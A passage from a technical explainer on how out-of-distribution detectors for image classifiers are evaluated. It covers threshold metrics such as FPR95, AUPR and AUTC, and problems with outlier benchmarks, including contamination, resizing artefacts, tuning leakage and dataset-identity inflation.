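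### Errors at a single threshold

FPR95 is the false alarm rate when the threshold is just low enough to catch 95% of the outliers:

$$\text{FPR95} = \text{FPR}(\lambda_{95}), \qquad \lambda_{95} = \max\{\lambda : \text{TPR}(\lambda) \ge 0.95\}$$

With only three outliers, a detector must catch all of them to catch 95%, so the threshold is 0.4 and the FPR95 is 25%. Lower is better, and a detector that scores inputs at random gets about 95%. The 95% level is arbitrary. Hendrycks and colleagues used 90% for text, and *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund, 2023) mentions work that uses 80%.

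The detector with the best AUROC may not have the best FPR95. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), therefore lists the winners on the two measures separately. For simple anomalies, the same few detectors mostly do best on both. For other anomalies, users have to decide whether they care more about overall ranking, false alarms or the speed of detection.

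Detection error is the average of the miss rate and the false alarm rate, and papers calculate it in two ways. One is to use the threshold at which the detector catches 95% of the outliers:

$$\text{DE}_{95} = 0.5 \times (1 - \text{TPR}(\lambda_{95})) + 0.5 \times \text{FPR}(\lambda_{95})$$

An FPR95 of 9.5% becomes 0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 9.5% = 7.25%. The other is to use whichever threshold gives the lowest average:

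$$\text{DE}_{\min} = \min_{\lambda}\left[0.5 \times (1 - \text{TPR}(\lambda)) + 0.5 \times \text{FPR}(\lambda)\right]$$

*Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) fixes the threshold at a 5% false alarm rate and averages that rate with the miss rate. *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks* (DeVries and Taylor, 2018) reports the minimum of this average over all thresholds. *Training Confidence-calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples* (2017) subtracts that minimum from 1 and calls the result detection accuracy.

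The two versions can differ a lot. A perfect detector has a minimum error of 0%, but the fixed version still counts half of the 5% of in-distribution inputs that are wrongly flagged at its threshold. This is why Liang and colleagues report a detection error of 2.5% for several tests in which their detector missed no outliers. The minimum never exceeds 50%, because flagging every input already achieves that, while the fixed version can go slightly higher.

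One of their results shows how much the measures can differ. They gave random noise to a CIFAR-100 classifier and used the top probability as the score. The AUROC was 84.3%, which is "good" on the rough scale. But when the threshold was set to accept 95% of CIFAR-100 photographs, the detector also accepted 99.2% of the noise images, and the detection error was 52.1%.

A detector can have a high AUROC but miss every noise image at a fixed threshold if the noise images all have similar scores. For example, if every noise image gets the same score and 16% of the real photographs score higher, the AUROC is 84%. A threshold that flags 5% of the photographs catches no noise, while one that flags slightly over 16% catches all of it. The minimum detection error in this simplified case is about 8%, compared with 52.5% at the 5% threshold.

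### Two meanings of FPR95

The formulas above treat outliers as the positive class. Many papers treat in-distribution inputs as positive instead, so a "false positive" is an outlier that the detector accepts. FPR95 then means the share of outliers missed when the detector accepts 95% of ordinary inputs. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues found papers following each convention and some that didn't state theirs. In the small example, the choice makes a large difference:

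| Measure | Outliers positive | In-distribution inputs positive |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 83% | 83% |
| AUPR (explained below) | 81% | 92% |
| FPR95 | 25% | 67% |
| Detection error at the FPR95 threshold | 12.5% | 33% |
| Minimum detection error | 12.5% | 12.5% |

The figure is 67% because the detector has to accept all four ordinary pictures, including the one scored 0.7, and so misses the outliers scored 0.6 and 0.4. The AUROC stays the same because reversing both the labels and the scores doesn't change which pairs are ranked correctly.

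The choice of which error rate to fix can reverse a ranking. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues simulated two detectors with the same AUROC, 84.7%. When each caught 95% of outliers, the first raised false alarms on 61% of ordinary inputs and the second on 46%, so the second looks better. With false alarms held at 5%, the first missed 46% of outliers and the second 80%, so the first looks better.

Papers still use both conventions. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) treats in-distribution inputs as positive, while *What Information Matters?* (2026), on data in the form of networks, and *MorphSNN* (2026), on brain-inspired "spiking" networks, count ordinary inputs wrongly flagged as outliers. OpenOOD seems to have switched conventions. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues list its first version among the papers that treat in-distribution inputs as positive,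 but in version 1.5 Zhang and colleagues treat outliers as positive. Results for outlier exposure also use different measures. Hendrycks and colleagues' 9.5% is a false alarm rate and Bitterwolf and colleagues' 19.5% is a miss rate, so comparing the two figures is little help in judging which network was better.

### When outliers are rare

TPR is computed only from outliers and FPR only from ordinary inputs, so neither depends on how common outliers are. However, the share of alarms that are real does depend on it. Suppose a detector has a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 9.5%, and one input in 1,000 is an outlier. Among 100,000 inputs, it flags 95 of the 100 outliers and about 9,490 of the 99,900 ordinary inputs, so only about 1% of its alarms are real.

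The false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1% for half the alarms to be correct. A detector whose alarms are 99% false is still better than no detector if missing an outlier does more than about 100 times as much harm as a false alarm.

The share of alarms that are real is called precision. If $\pi$ is the share of outliers among all inputs, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi\,\text{TPR}}{\pi\,\text{TPR} + (1-\pi)\,\text{FPR}}$$

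The AUPR is the area under the precision-recall curve, which plots precision against recall (another name for the TPR). A common way to calculate it is to set the threshold at each outlier's score in turn and average the precision. In the small example, the precision is 1/1 at 0.9, 2/3 at 0.6 and 3/4 at 0.4, for an average of 81%. If the test had ten copies of each ordinary picture, these fractions would become 1/1, 2/12 and 3/13, and the AUPR would drop to 47%, while the AUROC would stay at 83%.

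AUPR depends on the mix of inputs that the testers chose. A random detector's AUPR is roughly the share of positives in the test, which here are the outliers. Hendrycks and colleagues used one outlier for every five ordinary inputs, so the random level was about 17%. On CIFAR-10, outlier exposure raised the AUPR from 59.2% to 90.5%. In one of Hendrycks and Gimpel's earlier tests, outliers outnumbered CIFAR-10 photographs by two to one, and plain MSP got an AUPR of 97%. A random detector would have got 67% in that test, so the higher score doesn't show that plain MSP is the better detector.

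Hendrycks and Gimpel helpfully print the random level next to each AUPR. They tested whether the top probability of a part-of-speech tagger trained on newspaper text could separate newspaper text from blog posts. With newspaper text as the positive class, the AUPR was 88%, but the random level was 86% and the AUROC was only 61%.

*What Information Matters?* warns that the AUROC can look too optimistic when outliers are rare, and both it and *MorphSNN* recommend the AUPR for unbalanced data. That advice is sound only if the test has a realistic share of outliers. With one outlier for every five inliers, a detector with a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 9.5% has a precision of 67%, but with one outlier in 1,000 inputs, its precision is about 1%. The TPR and FPR at a stated threshold are more useful when the test's share is unrealistic, because readers can put their own $\pi$ into the formula.

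### Setting a threshold without outliers

To calculate FPR95 with outliers as the positive class, testers use the scores of the test outliers to set a threshold that detects 95% of them. Someone deploying a classifier can't do this because the outliers haven't arrived yet. The simplest alternative is to choose the threshold that accepts 95% of held-out in-distribution images. This sets the false alarm rate at about 5%, as long as ordinary inputs continue to resemble the held-out images, but leaves the miss rate unknown.

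The miss rate can then vary widely between sets of outliers. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues tested ODIN, Liang and colleagues' detector, on a CIFAR-10 classifier. ODIN divides the logits by a large temperature and slightly alters each picture to raise its top probability, which tends to rise more for ordinary pictures than for outliers. With the false-alarm rate set at 5%, ODIN missed 4.3% of pictures from Tiny ImageNet, a collection of everyday objects, and 50.9% of house numbers. The AUROC for house numbers was 89.9%, from which a reader would be unlikely to guess that ODIN missed half of them.

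Another option is to tune the threshold on a different set of outliers. In the same experiment, Humblot-Renaux and colleagues did this with CIFAR-100, picking the threshold at which the two error rates were equal. ODIN then missed 17.0% of house numbers and 0.5% of the Tiny ImageNet pictures, but wrongly flagged 19.6% of CIFAR-10 photographs.

DeVries and Taylor suggest setting the threshold without outliers, using in-distribution pictures that the classifier gets wrong as stand-ins. The threshold is set to separate these from the correctly classified pictures. They introduced this method partly because they found that a small change in the threshold could sometimes make a large difference to a detector. The stand-ins are easy to find, since any labelled test set contains some mistakes. However, the method assumes that outliers get scores similar to those of mistakes, and an outlier such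 as a pickup that the network confidently calls a truck would not.

The threshold problem also affects FPR95, which testers usually calculate separately for each outlier dataset, moving the threshold each time. Hendrycks and colleagues' CIFAR-10 classifier had an FPR95 of 4.8% for house numbers and 28.0% for CIFAR-100. A real system has one threshold and one stream of ordinary pictures. If it has to catch 95% of both the house numbers and the CIFAR-100 pictures, it needs the lower of the two thresholds, and its false alarm rate is 28.0% whatever kind of outlier turns up. The average FPR95 over all eight outlier sources was 9.5%, but no single threshold is guaranteed to deliver that false alarm rate.

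DeVries and Taylor avoided this in one test by pooling all their real outlier images and applying one threshold to the whole pool. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues recommend a single threshold for all datasets, chosen without using the test outliers.

### Averages over datasets and training runs

The 9.5% is an average over eight sources. Three are artificial (two kinds of random noise and a set of computer-generated blobs), and each had an FPR95 below 1%. The other five, all real photographs, averaged 14.9%.

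An average can also improve while detection of one kind of outlier doesn't. Hendrycks and colleagues trained a classifier on 365 types of scene, and outlier exposure lowered its average FPR95 from 63.5% to 28.2%. But for photographs of 69 other types of scene, probably the most relevant outliers in the test, FPR95 rose from 87.3% to 87.5%. Zhang and colleagues reduce this problem by averaging near and far outliers separately, and they publish the results for individual datasets in an online table.

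Retraining the same network with different random starting weights and a different order of pictures also gives a somewhat different detector. In the first version of OpenOOD, each result came from one training run. For version 1.5, Zhang and colleagues trained each CIFAR network three times and reported the standard deviation, a measure of the spread. For near outliers on CIFAR-10, MSP got an AUROC of 88.0% with a standard deviation of 0.25 points, and outlier exposure got 94.8% with a standard deviation of 0.21 points, so the gap between the methods was far larger than the spread between runs.

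Many published differences are smaller. For far outliers on CIFAR-10, the energy score averaged 91.2% and MSP 90.7%, with standard deviations of 0.9 and 0.4. These averages don't show which score is better. Both scores come from the same trained networks, so comparing them network by network would be more informative, although three networks are still very few. The most extreme case is OpenGAN, a detector that trains a GAN on the classifier's features instead of on pictures. It averaged 55%, with a standard deviation of more than 15 points.

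Reporting only the best run favors methods whose results vary a lot and researchers who do more runs. *Training Confidence-calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples* reports the best test result for each method. Hendrycks and colleagues averaged ten runs, which is safer.

FPR95 has a further source of noise because it depends on the outliers with the lowest scores. With all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test photographs and one outlier for every five, there are 2,000 outliers, and the 100 with the lowest scores determine the threshold. The AUROC uses every score, so it should usually be steadier.

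### The distance between scores

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues have a more basic objection to the AUROC. An AUROC of 100% means some threshold separates the two groups perfectly, but the gap between them could be wide or tiny. They argue that a wide gap is better in practice, because a threshold that is slightly off will still work.

They illustrate this with imaginary detectors whose scores run from 0 to 1. One has an AUROC of 98.5% and an FPR95 of 7.2%, and another has 99.0% and 4.0%. The second does better on the usual measures, but they would rather use the first because its scores for ordinary pictures and outliers are further apart.

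Their proposed measure, the area under the threshold curve (AUTC), starts from a plot of the false alarm rate and the miss rate against the threshold. It is the average of the areas under the two curves:

$$\text{AUTC} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\int_0^1 \text{FPR}(\lambda)\,d\lambda + \int_0^1 (1-\text{TPR}(\lambda))\,d\lambda\right)$$

A lower AUTC is better. A detector that scores every ordinary picture 0 and every outlier 1 has an AUTC of 0%, and a random detector has 50%. The first of the two imaginary detectors has an AUTC of 20.9% and the second 27.1%, which reverses their order. In another simulated pair, both detectors have an AUROC of 100%, but one has an AUTC of 5.2% and the other 42.7%.

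The formula is simpler than it looks. For scores between 0 and 1, the area under the false alarm curve equals the average score of the ordinary pictures, and the area under the miss curve equals 1 minus the average score of the outliers. Therefore

$$\text{AUTC} = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 - (\bar{S}_{\text{out}} - \bar{S}_{\text{in}})\right)$$

The AUTC depends only on the distance between the two averages. In the small example, the averages are 0.63 and 0.33, so the AUTC is 35%.

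This makes the measure sensitive to the units of the score, which Humblot-Renaux and colleagues list as a limitation. Suppose a formula stretches the scores in the example so that 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 become 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03, while 0.4, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9 become 0.96, 0.97, 0.98 and 0.99. The order is unchanged, so every threshold on the old scale has an equivalent on the new scale that flags the same pictures, but the AUTC improves from 35% to 14%. If the user sets the threshold to accept 95% of held-out pictures, the threshold moves with the scores and the stretching changes no decisions. A score with no natural limits, such as energy, must also be rescaled to the range from 0 to 1 before the AUTC is computed, and the AUTC depends on the rescaling method.

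The paper's comparison of real detectors gives mixed support. Besides ODIN, it covers SNGP, a network designed to preserve the distances between inputs in its features. On Tiny ImageNet pictures, SNGP had the better (lower) AUTC, 26.4% to ODIN's 33.6%, but ODIN had the better AUROC, 99.1% to 97.4%. When both had a 5% false alarm rate, ODIN missed 4.3% of these pictures and SNGP missed 14.1%, so AUROC was the better guide to performance at that rate.

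Humblot-Renaux and colleagues also point out that when they switched from one threshold to another, each detector's miss rate changed most on the dataset where its AUTC was worst. That is true, but in both cases the detector's AUROC was also worst on that dataset, so the AUTC gave no extra warning.

The paper mentions two other drawbacks. The AUTC rewards scores close to 0 and 1 even if the user wants the score to be the actual probability that an input is an outlier, and it gives misses and false alarms equal weight. The paper presents the AUTC as a complement to the existing measures, to be reported with both error rates at a fixed threshold. The measure has had some uptake. *Out of Distribution Detection for Efficient Continual Learning in Quality Prediction* (2025), a study of arc welding, describes it alongside the AUROC and FPR95.

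AUROC is a better default for comparing methods than the gap between average scores, because it doesn't depend on the units of the scores, the share of outliers or the choice of positive class. It is reasonable to worry that thresholds are fragile, but testing one threshold on many kinds of outlier addresses that worry more directly than measuring the gap. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues leave open whether detectors with a wider gap perform better on new outliers.

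## Which outliers are used, and how they distort the result

A high AUROC means little if some of the test outliers belong to classes the classifier was trained on, or if researchers used those outliers to build the detector. Both problems are common. Researchers can't randomly sample everything outside CIFAR-10's classes, so they take images from other datasets, most of which other people built for other purposes.

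### The OpenOOD datasets

When Zhang and colleagues compared the set-ups of more than 100 recent papers, they found so little agreement on outliers that it was very difficult to compare results directly. OpenOOD v1.5 prescribes the datasets for four image classifiers:

| Known classes | Near test outliers | Far test outliers | Auxiliary outliers | Validation outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 | TIN-597 | 20 held-out Tiny ImageNet classes |
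| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 | TIN-597 | 20 held-out Tiny ImageNet classes |
| ImageNet-200 | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O | ImageNet-800 | Held-out part of OpenImage-O |
| ImageNet | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O | None | Held-out part of OpenImage-O |

Tiny ImageNet has small pictures of 200 ImageNet classes, and Places365 has scenes. SSB-hard has 49,000 images from 980 classes of ImageNet-21K, the larger labelled collection that the standard ImageNet classes come from. The iNaturalist set shows plants, and OpenImage-O has general photographs that human labellers judged to be outliers. NINCO is a smaller set that its makers checked by hand. ImageNet-200 is a 200-class subset of ImageNet that takes less computing power.

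Researchers use validation outliers to choose a detector's settings, such as ODIN's temperature. They try several values, keep the one with the best AUROC on the validation outliers, and then score the test outliers. For the same purpose, Zhang and colleagues set aside 1,000 of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images and 5,000 of the 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set.

Auxiliary, validation and test outliers must not share any classes. To build TIN-597, Zhang and colleagues started with the 800 ImageNet classes that are not in Tiny ImageNet. They then used WordNet, a database that organises nouns by meaning, to remove 203 classes related to CIFAR's. They also removed 1,203 Tiny ImageNet pictures and 1,305 Places365 pictures that overlapped with CIFAR. They offer no auxiliary outliers for the full ImageNet because they found it too hard to avoid overlap with the test outliers.

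Each near group includes a dataset from the same source as the known classes. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, for example, both come from the 80 Million Tiny Images collection, so a detector can't distinguish them by camera, resolution or compression. Open-set recognition, a closely related field, often takes known classes and outliers from a single dataset, such as by training on six CIFAR-10 classes and using the other four as outliers. This limits differences in appearance well, but leaves very few classes on either side.

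The OpenOOD rule applies to the outliers' classes but not to the datasets they come from. TIN-597 and Tiny ImageNet both come from ImageNet, and the validation outliers come from datasets that also supply test outliers.

### Outliers that show a known class

ImageNet's thousand classes cover so many everyday things that photographs without any of them are hard to find. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, inspected 400 random images from each of the common outlier datasets and counted those that showed an object from any ImageNet class, even in the background. They ignored unclear cases, which made up at most 6.7% of a sample.

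| Outlier dataset | Contents | Images showing a known class |
|---|---|---|
| Places | 50 types of scene | 59.5% |
| Species | Wildlife and fungi | 57.0% |
| SSB-easy | ImageNet-21K classes | 53.4% |
| SSB-hard | ImageNet-21K classes | 41.6% |
| COOD | ImageNet-21K classes | 38.2% |
| ImageNet-1K-OOD | ImageNet-21K classes | 32.1% |
| 360 open-set classes | Classes from an older ImageNet competition | 26.9% |
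| Textures | Objects with 47 kinds of pattern | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | ImageNet-21K images that fool a classifier | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | General photographs | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 110 plant species | 2.5% |

With 400 images, each percentage has a margin of error of up to about five points, which doesn't change the findings much. OpenOOD v1.5 still uses both SSB-hard and Textures as test sets.

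Some of these images come from classes that overlap with ImageNet's. Places has a class for hayfields while ImageNet has one for hay, and the largest group in Species is fungi, most of which fit ImageNet's "mushroom". Others belong to a new class but also show an object from an ImageNet class, such as a table knife next to a plate, so removing overlapping classes isn't enough. Other researchers had already dropped four patterns from Textures, including "honeycombed" and "bubbly", but 20.0% of the remaining images showed an ImageNet class.

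The "striped" pictures in Textures often show zebras, an ImageNet class. This may partly explain why Li and colleagues found that ImageNet classifiers were as confident on striped textures as on ordinary ImageNet pictures.

A simple calculation gives an idea of how much contamination can distort a score. Suppose that a share $p$ of the test outliers actually shows known classes, and that these pictures get the same range of scores as ordinary ones. A perfect detector that accepts 95% of ordinary pictures will then also accept 95% of the mislabelled ones, so its measured miss rate will be $0.95p$. It wins every comparison between a real outlier and an ordinary picture, but only half of those between a mislabelled picture and an ordinary one. Its AUROC is therefore

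$$(1-p)\times 1 + p \times \tfrac{1}{2} = 1 - \tfrac{p}{2}$$

For Species, the miss rate would be 54%. For SSB-hard, the AUROC would be 79%, which Hendrycks and Gimpel's rough scale calls only "fair".

Bitterwolf and colleagues measured the effect by testing a vision transformer on the 400 images from each dataset, then again without the images that showed known classes. They compared two detectors, MSP and the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input's features are from the nearest class average, relative to how much those features normally vary. On Species, removing those images lowered the share of missed outliers by 25.6 percentage points for MSP and 33.2 for the Mahalanobis distance. On Places, the reductions were 19.6 and 26.3 points. Contamination made both detectors look worse than they were and hid part of the difference between them.

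The test can also penalise the better classifier when an outlier image contains a known object. In one photograph of an empty desert road, the vision transformer correctly recognised a pole, which is an ImageNet class, and gave it a high probability. ResNet-50, an older network, recognised nothing and gave a low top probability. The test counted this as a success for ResNet-50 and a failure for the transformer. On the Species dataset, more than 85% of one strong detector's "missed outliers" contained a known object.

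Not everyone will accept the strict definition behind these figures. Another image shows a flying fox, which is not an ImageNet class, in front of oranges, which are. Bitterwolf and colleagues count it as in-distribution, but someone who wants a warning whenever the main subject is unfamiliar would call it an outlier. The percentages include both such cases and plain errors like the hayfields, so the share of images that are wrong under any definition must be lower.

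### How NINCO was checked

Automatic filtering can't solve the problem, because a filter that reliably found known objects in difficult pictures would already be the detector that the dataset is supposed to test. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore checked every image in their dataset, NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects"), themselves. It has 5,879 images in 64 classes, 35 of which come from Species. The rest come from Places, ImageNet-21K, websites such as Flickr, and collections of food, objects and nursing-home interiors.

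NINCO's creators first checked whether each candidate class was really absent from ImageNet, using WordNet's definitions, biological classifications and Wikipedia. ImageNet classes often have several names, and NINCO excludes anything that fits even one of them. It excludes Sumatran orangutans, for example, because the names of ImageNet's class include the general word "orangutan" as well as the scientific name of the Bornean species. It accepts northern elephant seals because, unlike ImageNet's sea lions, they have no external ears.

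They then looked at each picture. Since nobody can keep a thousand classes in mind, the screen showed the five that a vision transformer ranked as most likely. They removed pictures that showed even part of a known object, were ambiguous, or lacked the intended subject, such as photographs of animal tracks. The suggested classes may have made them more likely to notice objects that a transformer recognises, so any known objects that remain are probably ones that current networks also fail to recognise.

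Detectors rank differently on NINCO than on the older datasets. For one vision transformer, ViM did best on the older datasets, but the Mahalanobis distance did best on NINCO, and a variant of that distance rose from sixth to second. NINCO's classes also differ from those in the older datasets, so contamination may not explain the whole change.

Performance also varies greatly between classes. With the best combination in the study, a vision transformer and the Mahalanobis distance, the detector had an average miss rate of 27.5% over the 64 classes when it accepted 95% of ordinary pictures. The detector missed 98% of Galápagos fur seals, which the network mostly took for sea lions and which people would also find hard. It missed 84% of doughnuts, which the network confused with bagels, although people would not find them hard.

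Bitterwolf and colleagues also built 17 sets of simple artificial images, such as plain black, white or grey ones, which a broken or covered camera might produce. They suggest reporting each set as a pass or a failure, with failure meaning a miss rate above 10%, because an average over many datasets would hide the failures. The Mahalanobis distance, which works very well on photographs with the right transformer, failed at least two of these tests on 21 or more of the 26 networks. With one modern convolutional network, it accepted every black, white and grey image, while plain MSP flagged them all.

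### Outliers that give themselves away

Some outliers have the opposite problem of being too easy to recognise. To test ODIN on CIFAR classifiers, Liang and colleagues shrank photographs from Tiny ImageNet and LSUN, a collection of scenes, to CIFAR's 32 by 32 pixels. Many later papers reused these files. In *CSI*, Tack, Mo and colleagues (2020) found that faulty image processing had left artificial noise in the files, and released corrected versions of both datasets. *Masked Contrastive Learning for Anomaly Detection* (2021) also shows resizing artefacts in the original files.

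A detector can score well on such files by responding to the noise, even if it cannot tell a church from a truck. Noise made poor auxiliary outliers for a similar reason. Zhang and colleagues leave the resized files out of OpenOOD v1.5 because the artefacts make detection trivial. They note that PyTorch-OOD, another software library for comparing detectors, still included them in 2023.

ImageNet-O is biased in the other direction. Its makers selected images to which a ResNet-50 gave high confidence, which partly selects for images that defeat that network and MSP. A poor result for MSP on ImageNet-O is therefore partly guaranteed, and a different network or detection score may look better there simply because nobody selected the images to defeat it.

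### Leakage through training and tuning

Otherwise suitable test outliers can give a misleading result if the detector's developers have already used them or similar ones. The first version of OpenOOD had this problem because its auxiliary and test outliers shared classes.

The original outlier exposure experiments may have had a milder form of this problem. For CIFAR, Hendrycks and colleagues used web pictures from 80 Million Tiny Images, which is also the source of CIFAR itself. They removed the CIFAR photographs, but the collection very probably still contained many other photographs of CIFAR-100's classes, including pickup trucks. Their result for CIFAR-100 may therefore come partly from training on the test classes. This overlap doesn't affect their results for house numbers or textures in the same way. The exact experiment is no longer easy to repeat with official data, because MIT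 withdrew the collection in 2020 over racist and misogynistic terms among its labels.

Tuning a detector on test outliers reveals less about them than training on them does, but it can still affect the result. Zhang and colleagues list several well-known detectors whose settings were chosen using test outliers, including ODIN, the Mahalanobis detector and OpenGAN. The Mahalanobis detector also fits one weight for each layer of the network, with a separate set of weights for every outlier dataset. A user who doesn't know what outliers to expect can't choose settings or fit weights this way. OpenGAN performed poorly in OpenOOD v1.5, possibly in part because it had to rely on separate validation outliers instead of the test outliers.

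A common compromise is to tune on some classes of an outlier dataset and test on the rest. *A noisy elephant in the room* (Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund, 2024), a study of classifiers trained on wrong labels, used 12 ImageNet classes as outliers, six for tuning the detectors and the other six as one of seven test datasets. Both groups come from ImageNet, although they share no classes. This probably distorted the result only slightly, because the other six test datasets came from elsewhere and the study reports the median over all seven.

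Another kind of leak occurs when the "unknown" class is one the network was trained on. Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, came across this while testing a detector on scanned documents. The detector switches off random parts of a network, records how the output changes, and flags documents whose pattern of changes is unusual. With memos as the outliers, its AUROC was 32.6%, well below chance, so it tended to rate memos as more normal than the documents it was supposed to accept.

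Treating memos as normal was in a sense right, because the network had learned them as one of its classes and they were among the documents that defined "normal" for the detector. Balachandran deleted the memos from the training data, retrained the network, and got an AUROC of 91.1%. With the Mahalanobis distance, the AUROC rose from 55.5% to 93.7%. Replacing the memos with advertisements, which the original network had never been trained on, also solved the problem, giving an AUROC of 93.6% without retraining.

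Balachandran used this contradiction to test for the error. A network that has learned a class separates it cleanly from the others, so a simple classifier given the labels can identify it almost perfectly from the network's outputs. Detectors that work without labels do badly because they treat the class as normal data. If the labelled classifier's AUROC is close to 100% and no detector reaches 65%, the outlier class has probably leaked. When a class is new but hard to detect, the labelled classifier usually scores lower too. For newsgroup posts about Mac hardware, the detectors got 51% to 60% and the labelled classifier got 88%.

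The test caught 18 of 20 deliberate leaks and raised one false alarm in 32 clean cases, though all 52 cases came from four trained networks. When Balachandran applied it to 24 standard pairs of datasets, it flagged only one, CIFAR-100 with CIFAR-10 as the outliers, which is simply a difficult pair. Standard benchmarks that take outliers from another dataset therefore seem free of this error. The risk is greater when someone builds a new near-outlier test by relabelling one of a dataset's own classes.

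### Recognising a dataset instead of novelty

A detector fitted on half of an outlier dataset and tested on the other half could learn to recognise the dataset, even though the halves share no images it could memorise. If the outliers are plants, for example, it might learn that anything resembling ImageNet's few flower classes is an outlier, which wouldn't help it detect images of house numbers.

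Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset identity, not novelty*, measured how much of a detector's score comes from this. They fitted detectors to the features of 11 unmodified networks trained on ImageNet and six kinds of unmodified network trained on CIFAR-100. The outliers were essentially OpenOOD's, with five datasets for ImageNet and six for CIFAR-100.

They split the ordinary pictures into halves $A$ and $B$, and each outlier dataset $t$ into halves $t_a$ and $t_b$. They then compared two ways of fitting the same detector:

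$$w(t) = \text{AUROC on } B \text{ and } t_b \text{ after fitting on } A \text{ and } t_a$$

$$h(t) = \text{AUROC on } B \text{ and } t_b \text{ after fitting on } A \text{ and the other datasets' first halves}$$

Both detectors use outliers and undergo the same test. The difference $w(t) - h(t)$, averaged over the datasets, measures how much the detector gains from earlier exposure to this particular dataset. Lee and Kang call this gain the inflation.

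They needed a reference score that uses no outliers at all. If $d_c$ is the squared Mahalanobis distance from a picture's features to the average of class $c$, their reference is

$$S(x) = \log \min_c d_c(x) - \log \text{Var}_c\, d_c(x)$$

An ordinary picture tends to be close to one class, and its distances to the classes differ a lot, so it gets a low score. An outlier tends to be roughly equally far from all of them, so it gets a high score.

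The table gives AUROC in percent. "Reported" is the figure a paper would usually publish, and "held out" is the figure when the fit excludes the whole test dataset.

| What the outliers determine | ImageNet, reported | ImageNet, held out | CIFAR-100, reported | CIFAR-100, held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (reference score) | 89.13 | 89.13 | 80.84 | 80.84 |
| One constant, tuned on a designated validation set | 89.40 | 89.41 | 80.74 | 80.73 |
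| One constant, tuned on the test dataset's other half | 89.91 | 89.39 | 82.28 | 80.75 |
| Linear fit to 13 summary numbers | 92.09 | 90.15 | 85.23 | 80.42 |
| Neural network fitted to the same 13 numbers | 93.37 | 89.84 | 87.62 | 79.77 |
| Linear fit to all features | 98.91 | 91.65 | 94.51 | 74.70 |

The linear fit to all features appears almost perfect on ImageNet, but its score drops 7.3 points to 91.65% when the test dataset is new. Some of the gain is real, since this is still 2.5 points above the reference score. On CIFAR-100, the fit loses 19.8 points and ends up well below the reference, so learning from outliers did more harm than good.

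The loss looks more serious at a fixed threshold. When the threshold accepted 95% of ordinary pictures, the reported miss rate of this fit was 5.0% on ImageNet and 26.2% on CIFAR-100, but 35.3% and 79.8% for new datasets.

The contamination in SSB-hard is another reason to distrust the 98.91%. For the five datasets to average that much, SSB-hard must have scored at least 94.5%, even if the other four scored 100%. But about 42% of its images show known classes, and if these looked like ordinary pictures of those classes, a perfect detector of unknown classes would score only about 79%. Some have the known object in the background and may look slightly unusual, but that is unlikely to explain so large a gap. The fit must be separating many pictures of known classes from ImageNet's own pictures of the same classes.

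Tuning one constant on the benchmark's designated validation set did not inflate the score on either collection, which is reassuring for the many detectors that have only one such setting. However, the check is not completely independent, because the designated datasets, OpenImage-O for ImageNet and Tiny ImageNet for CIFAR-100, are also among the test datasets. The constant was also of little use. It improved on the reference by less than 0.3 points on ImageNet and slightly lowered the score on CIFAR-100.

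### Why the score drops on a new dataset

Lee and Kang tested the obvious explanation, ordinary overfitting, in which a detector has so many adjustable parameters that it memorises its data. They gave the same 13 summary numbers to larger and larger neural networks. As the number of parameters grew from 13 to 540,000, the reported AUROC on ImageNet rose from 92.1% to 93.4%, while the held-out AUROC fell only slightly, from 90.2% to 89.8%.

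The information in the detector's inputs mattered much more. Lee and Kang fitted one detector to a picture's distances from every class in a fixed order, so it could learn, for instance, that outliers tend to be near class 37. They gave another detector the same distances sorted from smallest to largest, which removes the information about which class each distance belongs to. On ImageNet, the inflation was 8.3 points with the fixed order and 3.1 with sorting. On CIFAR-100, it was 16.8 and 6.8 points. The fixed order led to more inflation on all 17 kinds of network.

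For linear fits, a short formula predicts the loss. Let $\Delta_t$ be the arrow from the average features of ordinary pictures to those of outlier dataset $t$, in units that take the features' normal variation into account. A detector fitted on $t$ measures position along this arrow. A detector fitted on the other datasets measures position along their average arrow, which is at an angle $\theta_t$ to $\Delta_t$. If $d'$ is the gap between the average scores of outliers and ordinary pictures, in standard deviations, then

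$$d'_{\text{reported}} - d'_{\text{held out}} = \|\Delta_t\|\,(1 - \cos\theta_t)$$

If every outlier dataset lay in the same direction, the angle would be zero and the gap would not shrink. If the arrow has length 2 and the angle is 60 degrees, the gap shrinks from 2 standard deviations to 1, and the AUROC for normally distributed scores falls from 92% to 76%.

In the experiments, the cosine averaged 0.91 for inputs that hide the classes and 0.42 for inputs that reveal them. Over 274 combinations of network and input on ImageNet, the formula ranked the losses almost perfectly (rank correlation 0.97). The formula assumes that outliers and ordinary pictures vary in the same way around their averages, so it describes the neural networks only loosely. It also doesn't explain why different outlier datasets lie in such different directions.

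Fitting on more datasets helped. For the detector with distances in a fixed order, held-out AUROC on ImageNet rose from 84.8% with one fitting dataset to 90.1% with four. On CIFAR-100, it rose from 67.0% with one to 76.1% with five, which is still below the reference. Both figures were still rising when the last available dataset was added.

### What this implies for outlier exposure

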